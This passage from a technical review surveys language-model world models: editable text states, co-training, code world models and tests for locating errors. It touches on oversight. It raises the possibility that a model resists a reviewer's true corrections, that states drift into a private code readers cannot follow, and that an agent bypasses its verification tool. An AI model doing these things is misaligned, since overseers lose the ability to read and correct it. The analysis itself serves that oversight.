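A model could achieve high average accuracy without using the planned actions, because growing companies tend to keep growing and it could score well by extending the trend. To check this, Wang and colleagues took 60 simulated companies and continued each for ten weeks in three ways: with aggressive growth, with cost cutting and with no special instructions. They gave the model the shared starting point and the actions from one continuation, then tested whether its prediction was closer to that continuation's outcome than to the other two. Some predictions will be closer by luck, so the researchers subtracted the result of a forecasting model that ignores the actions.

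The full system had a small but statistically significant positive margin of 0.024, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. Earlier training stages had a margin of zero despite predictive gain, so the sensitivity to actions appeared only with the reward for intermediate states. Both history-based methods had negative margins. In one example, a company with $811,000 in cash spent heavily on growth and had $250,000 left after ten weeks. The system predicted $595,000, which was the right direction but less than 40% of the actual fall. The forecaster that ignores actions predicted a slight rise.

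In a second test, the researchers swapped in the actions from a different continuation and measured how much worse the prediction became. The score fell by an average of 0.0056, or about half a point out of 100, and in many cases it did not change. This matters for planning because a planner cannot choose well between two plans if the model predicts nearly the same future for both.

In the experiment closest to human editing, Wang and colleagues inserted a false entry into the state after the encoding stage, recording an outside shock that was costing the company $5,000 a week. They kept the actions the same and measured the loss of accuracy over 67 companies. The recursive version lost 11.1 points on average. The version with edits lost 5.4 points after learning from the teacher's examples, and the full system lost 1.7. A false entry about the company's response times, which don't affect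 the scored figures, made almost no difference to the accuracy of any of the three.

The researchers present this as robustness, which it is when the added fact is false. But the model might also resist true corrections. Suppose the company really has taken on a cost of $5,000 a week, the model has missed it, and a reviewer adds the same entry. The transition stage receives only the text of the state, not the history, so it cannot check whether the reviewer is right. Because the new entry conflicts with the others, the stage might give it as little weight as it gave the false one. This is an inference, as the paper did not test true corrections.

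The pattern over time gives the worry some support. The weekly loss would total $50,000 after ten weeks, so a model that applied the entry literally should lose more accuracy as the horizon grows. The full system instead lost 3.0 points at one week and 0.1 at ten. The recursive version seems to have changed its predictions too much, losing 8.0 points after one week, when the entry implied a difference of only $5,000. For the company with $811,000 in cash, a $5,000 error would lower accuracy by about 0.15 points. Accuracy only indirectly measures how far a prediction moved, and companies with little cash would lose more, but neither version appears to have simply subtracted $5,000 for each week.

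These experiments all compare predictions with simulated outcomes. No agent used the system to choose an action, so the experiments don't test whether decisions follow an edited state. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether better predictions would improve planning in a live environment.

### Training one model to act and to predict

Some training methods do start from the agent's decisions and treat prediction as a way to improve them. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, noticed that ordinary reinforcement learning wastes information. Whenever an agent acts, the environment returns an observation, but standard training uses only the final reward. Their method, PaW, trains the same network on both:

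loss = action loss + λ · prediction loss

The action loss makes rewarded actions more likely. The prediction loss trains the network to predict the text of the next observation from the history and the action just taken. The method has no encoding stage and no written state. After training, the agent chooses actions without writing a prediction.

Web pages are full of product codes and other strings that nobody could predict, and the usual cross-entropy loss gives the least predictable words the most influence on training. If the model gives the correct word a probability p, the gradient on that word's logit has size 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a random code. Lu and colleagues instead used a loss whose gradient has size p(1 − p), which is close to 0 for such words. They also ignored words to which the model already gave a probability above 0.2, and trained on the three quarters of actions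 about which the model was least certain.

On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, PaW raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 70.0% to 77.9%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the rate rose from 60.6% to 68.6%. Training took about 2% longer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the ALFWorld rate was 68.5%, lower than with no prediction training. To test whether the model was learning what actions do, Lu and colleagues paired actions with the wrong observations. The ALFWorld rate was then 72.2%, and with random words as targets it was 69.8%, so most of the benefit depended on the correct pairing. The gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which went from 77.6% to 80.6%.

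These gains are in task performance, which Wang and colleagues never measured. But an overseer can't read or correct what the network learned about the environment, because PaW leaves that knowledge in the network's parameters. The weight on prediction during training, λ, also shrinks as the agent succeeds more often, according to λ = 1 − (average reward / maximum reward). An agent that nearly always succeeds therefore gets almost no further training in prediction, and it might answer poorly if someone later asked it to predict the result of an action.

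In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use separate models for acting and predicting during training. The agent proposes several actions, a world model writes a predicted observation for each, and a third network estimates the chance of success from there. The agent then learns from these estimates. Its success rate on ALFWorld was 87.5%, compared with 63.5% for the same algorithm without a world model. A person could read the predictions that shaped the agent and find where they were weak. In a preliminary test, a world model of this kind exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. After training, though, the agent works without the world model, so editing a prediction would no longer affect what the agent does.

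### Whether training rewards readability

Neither Wang and colleagues' reward nor Lu and colleagues' loss includes a term for whether a person can understand the result. The states in Wang's system start out readable because the model learned from another model's ordinary English. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct format and accurate predictions. The same network writes and interprets the state, so a private code, like adding ten to every number in the Catalan example, would get as much reward as plain language. Researchers often discourage such drift with a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, but Wang and colleagues switched it off for Jericho and CEO-Bench and used little or none for ScienceWorld. They do not report that a private code emerged, and the examples they print look like normal English, but they did not ask people to read the states.

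An example from Gao and colleagues shows that a state can be useful without making sense. In a TextWorld game, the agent had just walked from a bathroom into a corridor. The model that could still read the history wrote a tidy state, with the player in the bathroom carrying a cookbook, and wrongly predicted the bathroom. The model that had to rely on its state correctly predicted the corridor, but its state included the entry "fried(cookbook)". The team's rewards did more than Wang's to encourage meaningful states. One term rewarded including the facts that appear in the predicted observation, and another penalised repetition and contradiction. When the team rewarded accuracy alone, most states did not even have a valid format.

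CEO-Bench offers a partial remedy, more or less by accident. Its environment has no decoding stage, so a program reads the cash and subscriber figures directly from the state and compares them with the true values. Those entries have to mean what they appear to mean, because a private code would fail this check. The program does not check the surrounding entries. In one case Wang and colleagues describe, the system predicted that a company would have no individual subscribers left after five weeks, when it actually had 3, but the same prediction put cancellations at 509 when there were 16. A reader cannot tell from the state alone which numbers were scored in training.

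A more direct approach is to reward the text for being true. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with visual input to describe the current situation and predict the next one before each action. A language model compares both statements with the true state of the simulator and rewards accurate ones. This comes closer to rewarding legibility than any prediction score does, because another model must be able to understand the text, but it requires a simulator that can supply the true state. Without this reward, agents required to write both statements averaged 0.76 across five tasks, compared with 0.67 for free-form thinking and 0.28 for no thinking. Adding the reward and a better way of assigning credit to individual turns brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 0.82.

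Software development can supply some of that truth without a simulator. Before each tool call, the coding agent in *ANTE* (2026) writes a short record containing a summary of the situation, a forecast of whether the command will run and a test will pass, and a decision on whether to trust the forecast. Running the command reveals the correct values, which then serve as training targets for the forecast. Rewards for good decisions train the reasoning, the decision and the action. As the paper describes it, neither signal applies directly to the summary, which a reviewer would probably read first.

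## World models written as program code

In the systems trained this way, a reviewer can correct an entry in the state but not the rule the network applies to it. With a code world model, the reviewer can correct the rule too, because the language model builds a simulation of the world instead of acting as one, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

### How the program gets written and used

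Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built such programs for board and card games. Their procedure has five steps:

1. An agent plays five games with random moves and logs every state, observation, legal action and reward.
2. A language model receives the logs and the rules in plain English, and writes Python functions for the parts of the game, such as the legal actions, the next state and the end of the game.
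3. The program runs on the logs. Each logged transition serves as a test, which the program passes if it predicts what happened and doesn't crash.
4. The error report from a failed test goes back to the language model, which writes a new version. This repeats until every test passes or the budget of calls runs out.
5. In real play, a planner chooses each move by searching in the program. Lehrach and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many imagined continuations and concentrates on moves that have gone well so far. It ran 1,000 of them before every move.

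For the corridor, the second step might produce this:

```python
def initial_state():
    return {"agent": 3, "key": "cell 1", "door": "locked"}

def legal_actions(state):
    return ["left", "right"]

def is_finished(state):
    return state["agent"] == 5

def next_state(state, move):
    new = dict(state)
    target = state["agent"] + (1 if move == "right" else -1)
    if target < 1 or target > 5:
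        return new                      # end of the corridor
    if target == 4 and state["door"] == "locked":
        if state["key"] != "carried":
            return new                  # no key, so the agent stays put
        new["door"] = "open"
    if target == 1:
        new["key"] = "carried"
    new["agent"] = target
    return new
```

Suppose the first version lacked the check for the key. If the logs contain a failed attempt at the door, the program will predict cell 4 where the log has cell 3, and the language model will receive that mismatch. If nobody tried the door without the key, the faulty program will pass. (A program can even pass its transition tests and then lose in play, as *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found.)

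If somebody replaces the lock with a push bar that opens for anyone, a person can delete the two lines that check for the key. The next search will then return two moves to the right instead of the six-move plan, without any retraining. Changing "locked" to "open" in the state would have the same effect this time, but the edited rule also applies the next time the agent starts in front of a closed door. The plan has to change because the planner has no other source of information about the corridor. That guarantee depends on the fifth step, and it no longer holds if the agent may choose its moves some other way.

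### From gridworlds to card games

Two groups developed the method independently in 2024. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had an agent write a program as it explored gridworlds and revise the program to account for what it had experienced. The agent was also optimistic by design, meaning that it looked for a program under which a planner could reach a reward. In the corridor, an optimistic agent that had never touched the door might assume that it opens freely and try it. The attempt would either succeed or give the agent the observation it needed to correct its program.

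In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write world models as code from recorded episodes, usually ten per task. Their method, GIF-MCTS, uses tree search to develop each program. At each step, the language model writes new lines, revises code that made a wrong prediction, or fixes a crash. They tested the method on 18 standard control problems and scored the resulting plans on a scale where 0 matches random play and 1 matches a planner with access to the true environment. On problems with discrete actions, GPT-4 Turbo's programs had an average accuracy of 0.91 and a planning score of 0.81. On problems with continuous actions, many of which involve simulated physics, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26.

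Planning scores were lower than accuracy partly because the samples contained few endings, so programs often failed to recognise success. Code can be mostly right and still nearly useless for planning. In a simplified monster-fighting game, a program with an accuracy of 0.71 had a planning score of 0.31, and another with an accuracy of 0.64 was no better than random play. Only a perfect program matched the true environment.

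Lehrach and colleagues extended the method to games with opponents, chance and hidden cards. A poker player cannot run the program from the current state, because the opponent's cards are hidden. The language model therefore writes one more function, which proposes a complete history of deals and moves that fits what the player has seen. This function can also be tested automatically, because replaying the history in the program must reproduce the player's observations. The tests show that a proposed deal is possible, but not that likely deals are proposed more often than unlikely ones, so the function is a rough substitute for a belief state.

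These results cover the five games with hidden information, where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the code. The accuracies were measured on games that were not used to write it.

| Game | Calls to the language model | Transition accuracy | Hidden-history accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leduc poker | 4.4 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Quadranto (new) | 6 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Bargaining | 23 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Hand of war (new) | 144 | 0.981 | 0.936 |
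| Gin rummy | 500 | 0.746 | 0.538 |

The other five games had no hidden information, and the programs for all of them were correct. Planning with these programs worked about as well as planning with the real game code, and the planner beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose moves directly. Across all ten games, four of them invented for the study, the planner beat or matched Gemini in nine. Its success at gin rummy is weak evidence of the program's quality, because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that gin rummy's scoring, which has several stages, each with its own conditions, was too intricate to infer from a few games.

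Those programs used logs that revealed the hidden cards. Without that information, hidden-history accuracy in Bargaining fell from 1.000 to 0.674, although the planner still beat or matched Gemini.

The name "code world model" is also easy to confuse with CWM, a language model that Meta released in 2025. Meta trained CWM on traces of running Python programs so that it would learn to simulate their execution (*Code World Model*, 2026). CWM predicts what code will do, but its knowledge is in its weights, not in a program that a reviewer could correct.

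### Planning through a program or through predictions

When a language model predicts each step itself, it may make a mistake at any step. If it gets each step right with probability 1 − ε, and its errors are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. At 95% accuracy per step, about 36% of 20-step predictions are right at every step.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 in three small simulated worlds. The model received the rules in writing and either turned them into a program or used them to predict each next state directly. The programs matched the true simulator exactly in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while the direct predictions did not match it exactly in any run.

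They then tested decisions in one of these worlds, a software project with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. At every step, the number of bugs grows by a quarter of the debt, rounded down. The planner tried every short sequence of actions in its world model, then carried out the first action of the best one in the true simulator. The score after 12 steps was the amount of work shipped, minus the number of bugs and half the debt.

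| Basis for decisions | Steps ahead | Score | Planning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified program | 3 | 7.5 | 0.03 s |
| True simulator | 3 | 7.5 | under 0.01 s |
| Simple heuristic, no world model | none | 5.0 | under 0.01 s |
| Random actions | none | 3.8 | not reported |
| Language model's predictions | 2 | 0.0 | 86 s |

The score of zero combines false predictions with unreadable replies, because the software treated an action as having no effect when it could not parse the language model's reply as a state. Schwoebel and colleagues did not report how common each failure was. They argue that planning through an unverified model was worse than not planning, whichever failure was to blame. That is true of this setup, but if most of the failures were unreadable replies, a stricter output format might have fixed much of the problem. The planner also looked one fewer step ahead with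 the language model, because of the cost. The test used one small world and one small model, so it is not a good guide to the size of the gap in frontier systems.

These programs can also generate training examples, which is the use the paper's title refers to. Training on examples from 60 simulated medical specialties raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37% to 66% on 20 unseen specialties in the same family. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 3 points, which was within the margin of error. This training puts knowledge from the programs into the model's weights, so correcting a program later doesn't change the model unless it is trained further.

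### Does a capable agent need the program?

Since then, language models have become good enough at coding to write throwaway scripts whenever they need them, so it is less obvious that making them maintain a full simulator still helps. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and must work out what its actions do and how to win. Its score, out of 100, depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with first-time human players.

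*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a program for each game, checked it against everything seen so far, simplified it and planned through it. With GPT-5.5 it scored 58.12 on the 25 public games. To find out which of these requirements mattered, its developer built four versions of a simpler agent. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, added one set of requirements at a time:

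- The textual agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The executable agent also maintains a simulator and planning code, organised as it likes.
- The simplification agent also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification agent also receives fixed function templates and test programs. The tests replay every recorded action, and the simulator must reproduce each resulting picture exactly, cell by cell.

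All four agents could write and run Python, so the study compares requirements for maintaining a world model, not access to code. Each agent played every game once at each setting.

| Language model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
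| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Requiring a simulator helped in only one of the four rows and lowered the GPT-5.5 agent's score by 7.69 points at high effort. The full verification package scored highest in all four, but its lead over plain text ranged from 2.27 to 13.05 points. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price. Switching to a better language model or giving it more time to reason often made a larger difference than any of the requirements.

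In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, the verification agent scored 98.97 and the textual agent scored 92.34. At maximum effort, the scores were 98.77 and 95.97, and both agents completed all 183 levels. The textual agent did so with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and at less than a third of the verification agent's token cost. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games became public, so its training data may have included them.

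Single runs can also be misleading. On one game at the strongest GPT-5.5 setting, the verification agent scored 4.76 and the textual agent scored 90.56, although the verification agent had done well on the same game at other settings. The verification agent also received templates and tools along with the tests, so testing alone may not explain its lead.

The simulator therefore seems to be an expensive addition that improves performance less as the agent nears the maximum score. The score doesn't measure the simulator's value for oversight. A reviewer can run a simulator to see what it predicts for a move the agent has not made, which is impossible with a page of notes. But Rodionov's software did not force any agent to use its simulator to choose moves. The verification agent was instructed to use its planner, but nothing checked whether it did. Deleting a rule from its program might therefore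 leave its next move unchanged, unlike in Lehrach and colleagues' design.

### When nobody supplies the symbols

The corridor program starts with names for the agent, the key and the door. An ARC-AGI-3 agent starts with coloured cells and must decide what counts as an object before it can write any rule. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, extended WorldCoder to handle this problem. Their agent keeps three linked accounts of a game:

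- notes in plain English, which can hold half-formed ideas and open questions;
- counts of what has happened when the agent took each action on each type of object;
- a Python program that extracts objects from the picture, predicts the next state and defines the goal.

The counts help to reveal missing variables. Suppose the agent has moved right from cell 3 ten times, and six attempts failed while four succeeded. The game is deterministic, so a mixed record means that the state leaves something out. The agent looks for a distinction that separates the outcomes, and in the corridor it would find the key. It then assigns each resulting group an exploration priority:

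priority = 1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (1 + number of observations)

The formula would give the undivided record a priority of 1 − 6/11, or about 0.45. After the split, the priorities are 1 − 6/7 ≈ 0.14 without the key and 1 − 4/5 = 0.20 with it. An interaction that the agent has tried only once gets 0.50, so it takes priority over all three.

When the program mispredicts, the agent stops its current plan, collects a few related examples and rewrites the code. Otherwise it plans towards the goal or investigates something uncertain. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system scored 78.4 and completed 20 of the 25 public games. A reduced version without the counts scored 58.2 and completed 12. In nine games where the two versions progressed differently, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced version 449. Both wrote nearly everything they discovered into their programs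 (99.9% and 96.4%), so the reduced version failed mainly because it did not try the right things.

With GPT-5.5 at high effort, OPINE-World scored 84.3, compared with 0.5 for the language model alone. Rodionov's textual agent reached 58.85 with the same language model at the same effort, so most of OPINE-World's gain probably comes from sources other than the code world model, largely tools and a lasting workspace. The comparison is imperfect because the two setups differ in other ways, including the limit on actions.

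The plain-English notes helped even when agents also had a program. In a five-game comparison, agents without the notes needed more actions, rewrites and tokens per level. Courtis and colleagues found that the notes preserved rejected explanations and the evidence for current ones, so the agent did not have to reconstruct why a rule was there. A human editor could also use them to see the reasons for a rule.

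Courtis and colleagues also measured how much editing a program needed after a rule changed. When one local mechanic changed, code organised with the help of the counts needed fewer edits than either a single large function or a strict division by object type. The strict division sometimes committed the agent early to the wrong types, which took a lot of work to undo. When a new level added several mechanics at once, all the designs needed extensive changes. Replacing the lock in the corridor means deleting two lines, but in a larger program the same kind of correction could affect many functions.

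OPINE-World usually took fewer actions than WorldCoder on the simpler gridworlds that WorldCoder was built for. On the first attempt at a small room with a key and a door, OPINE-World used 1.06 times the minimum number of actions, while WorldCoder used 2.45 times the minimum. WorldCoder's planner found no solution to two of the six gridworlds within 24 hours of computing time. However, WorldCoder mastered a two-box version of the puzzle game Sokoban in fewer episodes than OPINE-World (12.0 versus 16.7).

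### Programs combined with neural networks

Some systems use code only for the part of the world that follows clear rules. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, let a language model assign a probability pᵢ to each candidate next state. Python rules then score the same candidates, typically from −1 to 1, and the system picks the candidate with the highest adjusted value:

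adjusted value = pᵢ · exp(γEᵢ), with γ = 1 + (largest log p − smallest log p)

Eᵢ is the weighted sum of the rule scores. Suppose the agent in the corridor moves right from cell 3 without the key, and the language model gives 0.9 to "the agent enters cell 4" and 0.1 to "the agent stays in cell 3". Then γ is 1 + ln 9, or about 3.2. If a rule scores the first candidate −1, that candidate's adjusted value falls to 0.9 · e⁻³·², or about 0.037, and the second candidate now has the higher value. With γ set this way, one rule at full strength outweighs any difference between the language model's values for the candidates, unless other rules offset it.

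GPT-5-mini wrote the rules by looking at groups of the smaller model's errors, and the system kept a rule only if it improved accuracy on development questions. The language model then trained mostly on examples that the rules did not cover. On multiple-choice questions about the next state, the accuracies in percent were:

| World model | ScienceWorld, Llama 1B | ScienceWorld, Qwen 4B | WebShop, Llama 1B | WebShop, Qwen 4B |
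| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained language model alone | 61.7 | 68.5 | 45.9 | 46.1 |
| Rules alone | 54.7 | 58.4 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| Both | 68.3 | 71.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 |

In ScienceWorld, each part handled some of what the other missed. In the online shop, where pages follow fixed patterns, the rules handled nearly everything.

*WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also extracts rules from an agent's experience and turns them into code that corrects a language model's predictions. Its agent reached a 98% success rate on the household tasks in ALFWorld after four rounds of learning. According to Zhao and colleagues, however, WALL-E returns the output of its code to the language model as feedback, which the model still has to interpret. They tested an earlier version that places the rules in the prompt as text. For the untrained Llama model, this raised ScienceWorld accuracy from 32.3%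 to 38.3%, while scoring the candidates directly raised it to 48.8%. After training, the rules in the prompt lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 59.5%. A person could read the rules in either system. However, a small model can ignore a rule in its prompt, while a rule in the scoring formula always affects the score. If the language model generates the candidates, a rule still cannot select an outcome that the model never proposed.

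*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) separates choosing the form of a law from fitting its constants. The system turns images into lists of objects and positions, and a language model proposes six programs with different mechanisms and adjustable constants. An optimiser fits the constants to recorded motion, and the system keeps the program that predicts best over five steps. Bai and Xiong separated the two tasks because earlier methods often predicted single steps correctly using the wrong law. For a robot arm with two joints, all six earlier methods they tested moved the fingertip as if it were a free point instead of calculating its position from the joint angles, an error that adjusting the constants cannot fix.

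Across four control tasks, Bai and Xiong's full system averaged 76.9% to 91.2% success, depending on the language model. The best earlier method with the same language model averaged 45.3% to 55.3%. For the hardest task, pushing a T-shaped block, the language model needed further rounds of writing and testing general-purpose collision code, and the system recovered the block's shape from the recordings. Working from images alone, the system averaged 87.6%, slightly above the 85.8% of LeWM, a neural world model whose laws people cannot read.

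In *Code World Model*, a coding agent maintains a program that determines how a visual world changes, and a neural video model turns the program's state into realistic images. A person can then edit what happens in the world without understanding how the video model draws it.

### Where code fits badly

Code suits domains with stable rules and variables that people can name. Such domains include more than games. For example, Li and colleagues describe a system that represents websites as a fixed set of pages and transitions. In other domains, writing the world model as code raises several difficulties at once.

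Randomness and noise interfere with the tests in the third step, which assume one right answer. If a customer arrives with probability 0.3, a correct program can still produce output that differs from the log. Schwoebel and colleagues handled this in a simulated queue by adding a random seed to the state, but they had told the language model the probability. *CASSANDRA* applied WorldCoder only to the deterministic variables of its environment and left out profit, which was partly random. Noise from a camera will make an exact test reject correct programs, and loosening the test will let some wrong ones pass.

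World models are even harder to write when the rules are unknown. When Schwoebel and colleagues withheld the written rules of the software project and supplied only records of random actions, accuracy on their test cases fell from 1.00 to 0.43. Larger language models did no better (0.33 and 0.43), because random play rarely built up enough debt to reveal how debt causes bugs. Choosing informative actions helped more than using a larger model. In a related test with 108 candidate rules, an agent that chose such actions identified the true rule in all five trials, while random actions failed in two. Adding rules also reduced accuracy, even when the rules were given in writing. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 1.00 with four interacting rules to 0.53 with eight and 0.15 with sixteen. Stronger coding models should handle more rules, though a much larger model failed on gin rummy.

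Vague social facts may be the worst fit for program code. An agent negotiating with a supplier could set a variable called `supplier_trust` to 0.6 and subtract 0.1 after each late reply. The program would run and anyone could read it, but nobody could test the rule, because no log contains the true value of the supplier's trust. Two reviewers could also disagree about what 0.6 means. The sentence "the supplier sounded irritated by the late reply" is less precise, but a reviewer can compare it with the supplier's email.

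## Testing a world model and locating its errors

Every entry in a debuggable world model has a meaning that somebody can check. A reviewer can check "door: locked" by trying the door, but nobody could debug a `supplier_trust` value of 0.6, because nobody could show that it was wrong. Replaying any step also gives the same prediction. This is usually true of program code but may not be true of a language model predicting in text. When a prediction fails, a tester can trace the failure to a single entry or rule, correct it without disturbing the rest of the model, and rerun every earlier test to confirm that the rest still works.

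### One failed run and four possible faults

Suppose the agent in the corridor starts in cell 3 without the key, tries to move right, and stays in cell 3 because the door is locked. The move was a mistake, and any of four faults could have caused it.

| Fault | What went wrong | Predicted position | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | The record has "door: open" | cell 4 | Change one entry |
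| Rule | The program lacks the check for the key | cell 4 | Add the check |
| Goal | The program has cell 3 as the goal | cell 3 | Change 3 to 5 |
| Choice of action | The planner looks five moves ahead, finds no route and moves right by default | cell 3 | Look six moves ahead |

The program's prediction narrows the search for the error. If the program predicted cell 4, the tester compares the record with the real door, corrects any wrong entry and runs the move again. If the program still predicts cell 4, the rule is wrong, whether or not the record was wrong too.

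If the prediction was cell 3, the model handles the door correctly, and the fault is in the goal or the planner. The tester can call `is_finished` on the final state. If it returns "true", the goal is wrong, because it led the planner to count a failed move that leaves the agent in cell 3 as success. If it returns "false", a longer search in the same model will find the six-move plan, which shows that the planner stopped one move too soon.

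Goals need their own test because a program can predict every movement correctly and still have the wrong goal. *Tycho* (2026) describes a system that learns programs for ARC-AGI-3 games and checks outcomes separately from motion for this reason. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* has a tool that compares each predicted picture with the real one while a plan is running, stops the plan at the first mismatch, and saves the evidence. In the corridor, the tool would catch the wrong state or rule after one move but miss the other two faults because they produce no mismatch. The agent could also bypass the tool.

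Sometimes the environment causes the failure, for instance if somebody has taken the key out of the corridor. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors* (2025) tests for this with an independent planner that can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use its model. The method attributes the failure to the agent if the planner can complete the task safely, and to the environment if no safe plan exists. It does not identify which part of the agent failed.

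### Passing the test and still losing

An acceptance test is the check a world model must pass before a planner may use it. Simple checks, such as whether probabilities add up to one, can miss many errors. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that a generated world model can run and have a plausible structure but still misrepresent the situation.

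Replaying logged transitions is a much stricter test, but a program can get every transition right and still be a poor basis for decisions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Javier Aguilar Martín, July 2026) showed this with a chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues, played on a 5 by 5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opposing general. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals survive for 100 moves. The tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5%. Planners reached move 100 far more often, in 43% of games by one count and 28% by another.

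GPT-5.4-mini then wrote programs for this game from plain-English rules that left out the tiebreak. A sample of random games served as both the examples and the acceptance test. Each program that passed became the world model for a planner, which played against an identical planner that used the true rules. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| World model | Who wrote it | Passed the test | Average score |
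| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rules | a person | not applicable | 0.495 |
| True rules without the tiebreak | a person | not applicable | 0.404 |
| Program from incomplete rules | GPT-5.4-mini | 9 of 20 | 0.345 |
| Program from complete rules | GPT-5.4-mini | 20 of 20 | 0.471 |

The 0.404 comes from a hand-written stand-in that differs from the true game only in lacking the tiebreak, so that omission alone accounts for the drop of 0.091 from 0.495 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117). The programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote did worse, probably because they also had other small flaws. Ten of the twenty samples happened to include a game that the tiebreak decided, and all ten programs tested on those samples failed, so the test caught the omission whenever the sample could reveal it. Nine of the other ten programs passed.

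A more detailed accuracy score would not have helped much. The programs that passed were at least 98% accurate on the states their planners visited, because the tiebreak matters in fewer than 1% of those states. But if a program treats move 100 as a draw, its planner has no reason to get ahead in pieces by then, while its opponent does have one.

Aguilar Martín had to search for a rule that strongly affects skilled play but rarely comes up in random games. In Connect Four, every rule that strongly affected skilled play also came up in at least 12% of random games, often enough for a test to catch it. Small games with complete rules showed almost no gap between passing the test and being correct. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect planning. The gap appears when skilled behaviour leads to states that random behaviour rarely reaches, which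 may be common on long tasks. In an online shop, for example, random clicking seldom leads to the payment page, which a purchasing agent should reach.

### How often a test misses a rare rule

Let rarity be the probability that a random game triggers the rule. One game then misses the rule with probability 1 − rarity, and N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − rarity)^N. If the test misses the rule, the faulty program goes into use and lowers the planner's score by the play cost. The expected loss is therefore

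danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 0.025, this gives:

| Random games in the test | Chance of missing the rule | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.603 | 0.055 |
| 40 | 0.363 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

(The paper's table has somewhat higher values because it uses a rounded play cost of 0.12.) Solving for N shows that a test needs 182 games to reduce the chance of missing this rule to 1%, and about 1,840 games for a rule ten times rarer. Testers don't know how rare an undiscovered rule is, so the formula is more useful for judging a test than for certifying a program.

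The second factor is proved, assuming the games are independent. The play cost was measured for one game and one planner. Aguilar Martín also proved that it cannot exceed the probability that the planner's search consults the faulty part of the model at least once during a game. Using a single play cost for rules of different rarity is an approximation, but some evidence supports it. When the move limit rose from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the planner's share stayed between 18% and 28%.

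N counts only fresh games, so replaying the same 40 after each revision doesn't increase it. If each revision is tested on new games and the process stops at the first pass, a faulty program has several chances to pass. A test of 120 games fails to detect a missing tiebreak 4.6% of the time, but over seven attempts the chance of at least one such failure is about 28%. In one series of this kind, 6 of 20 GPT-5.4-mini programs passed without the tiebreak.

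### Why more examples did not restore the rule

If no game in the sample reaches the tiebreak, programs with and without the tiebreak rule make identical predictions, and no person or machine could tell from those games which program is right. The obvious remedy is to add games that the tiebreak decides.

Aguilar Martín tried this in several ways. With 54 examples from real games and up to 12 rounds of revision, programs by the smaller and the larger GPT-5.4 model both stalled at 95.9% accuracy, and neither included the tiebreak. With 120 examples built from artificial positions, the larger model's program fell to 0.4% accuracy, so the attempted repair broke rules that the model had coded correctly before. These results come from one program per condition. In a larger series of 120 runs, with starting samples of 40 to 200 games, no program included the tiebreak.

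Aguilar Martín found and reported a flaw in the series. The error messages sent to the language model stopped after 200 characters and never showed the correct values. Twelve more runs with full messages also failed to produce the rule. In nine of them, the program got almost everything right except the tiebreak.

By contrast, when the plain-English rules included the tiebreak, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules rather than infer them. In one trial, Claude Sonnet identified the conflicting examples but concluded that a draw at move 100 already matched the specification, so it followed the incomplete rules instead of the data. A reviewer who spots a missing rule should therefore state it in words rather than only supply examples.

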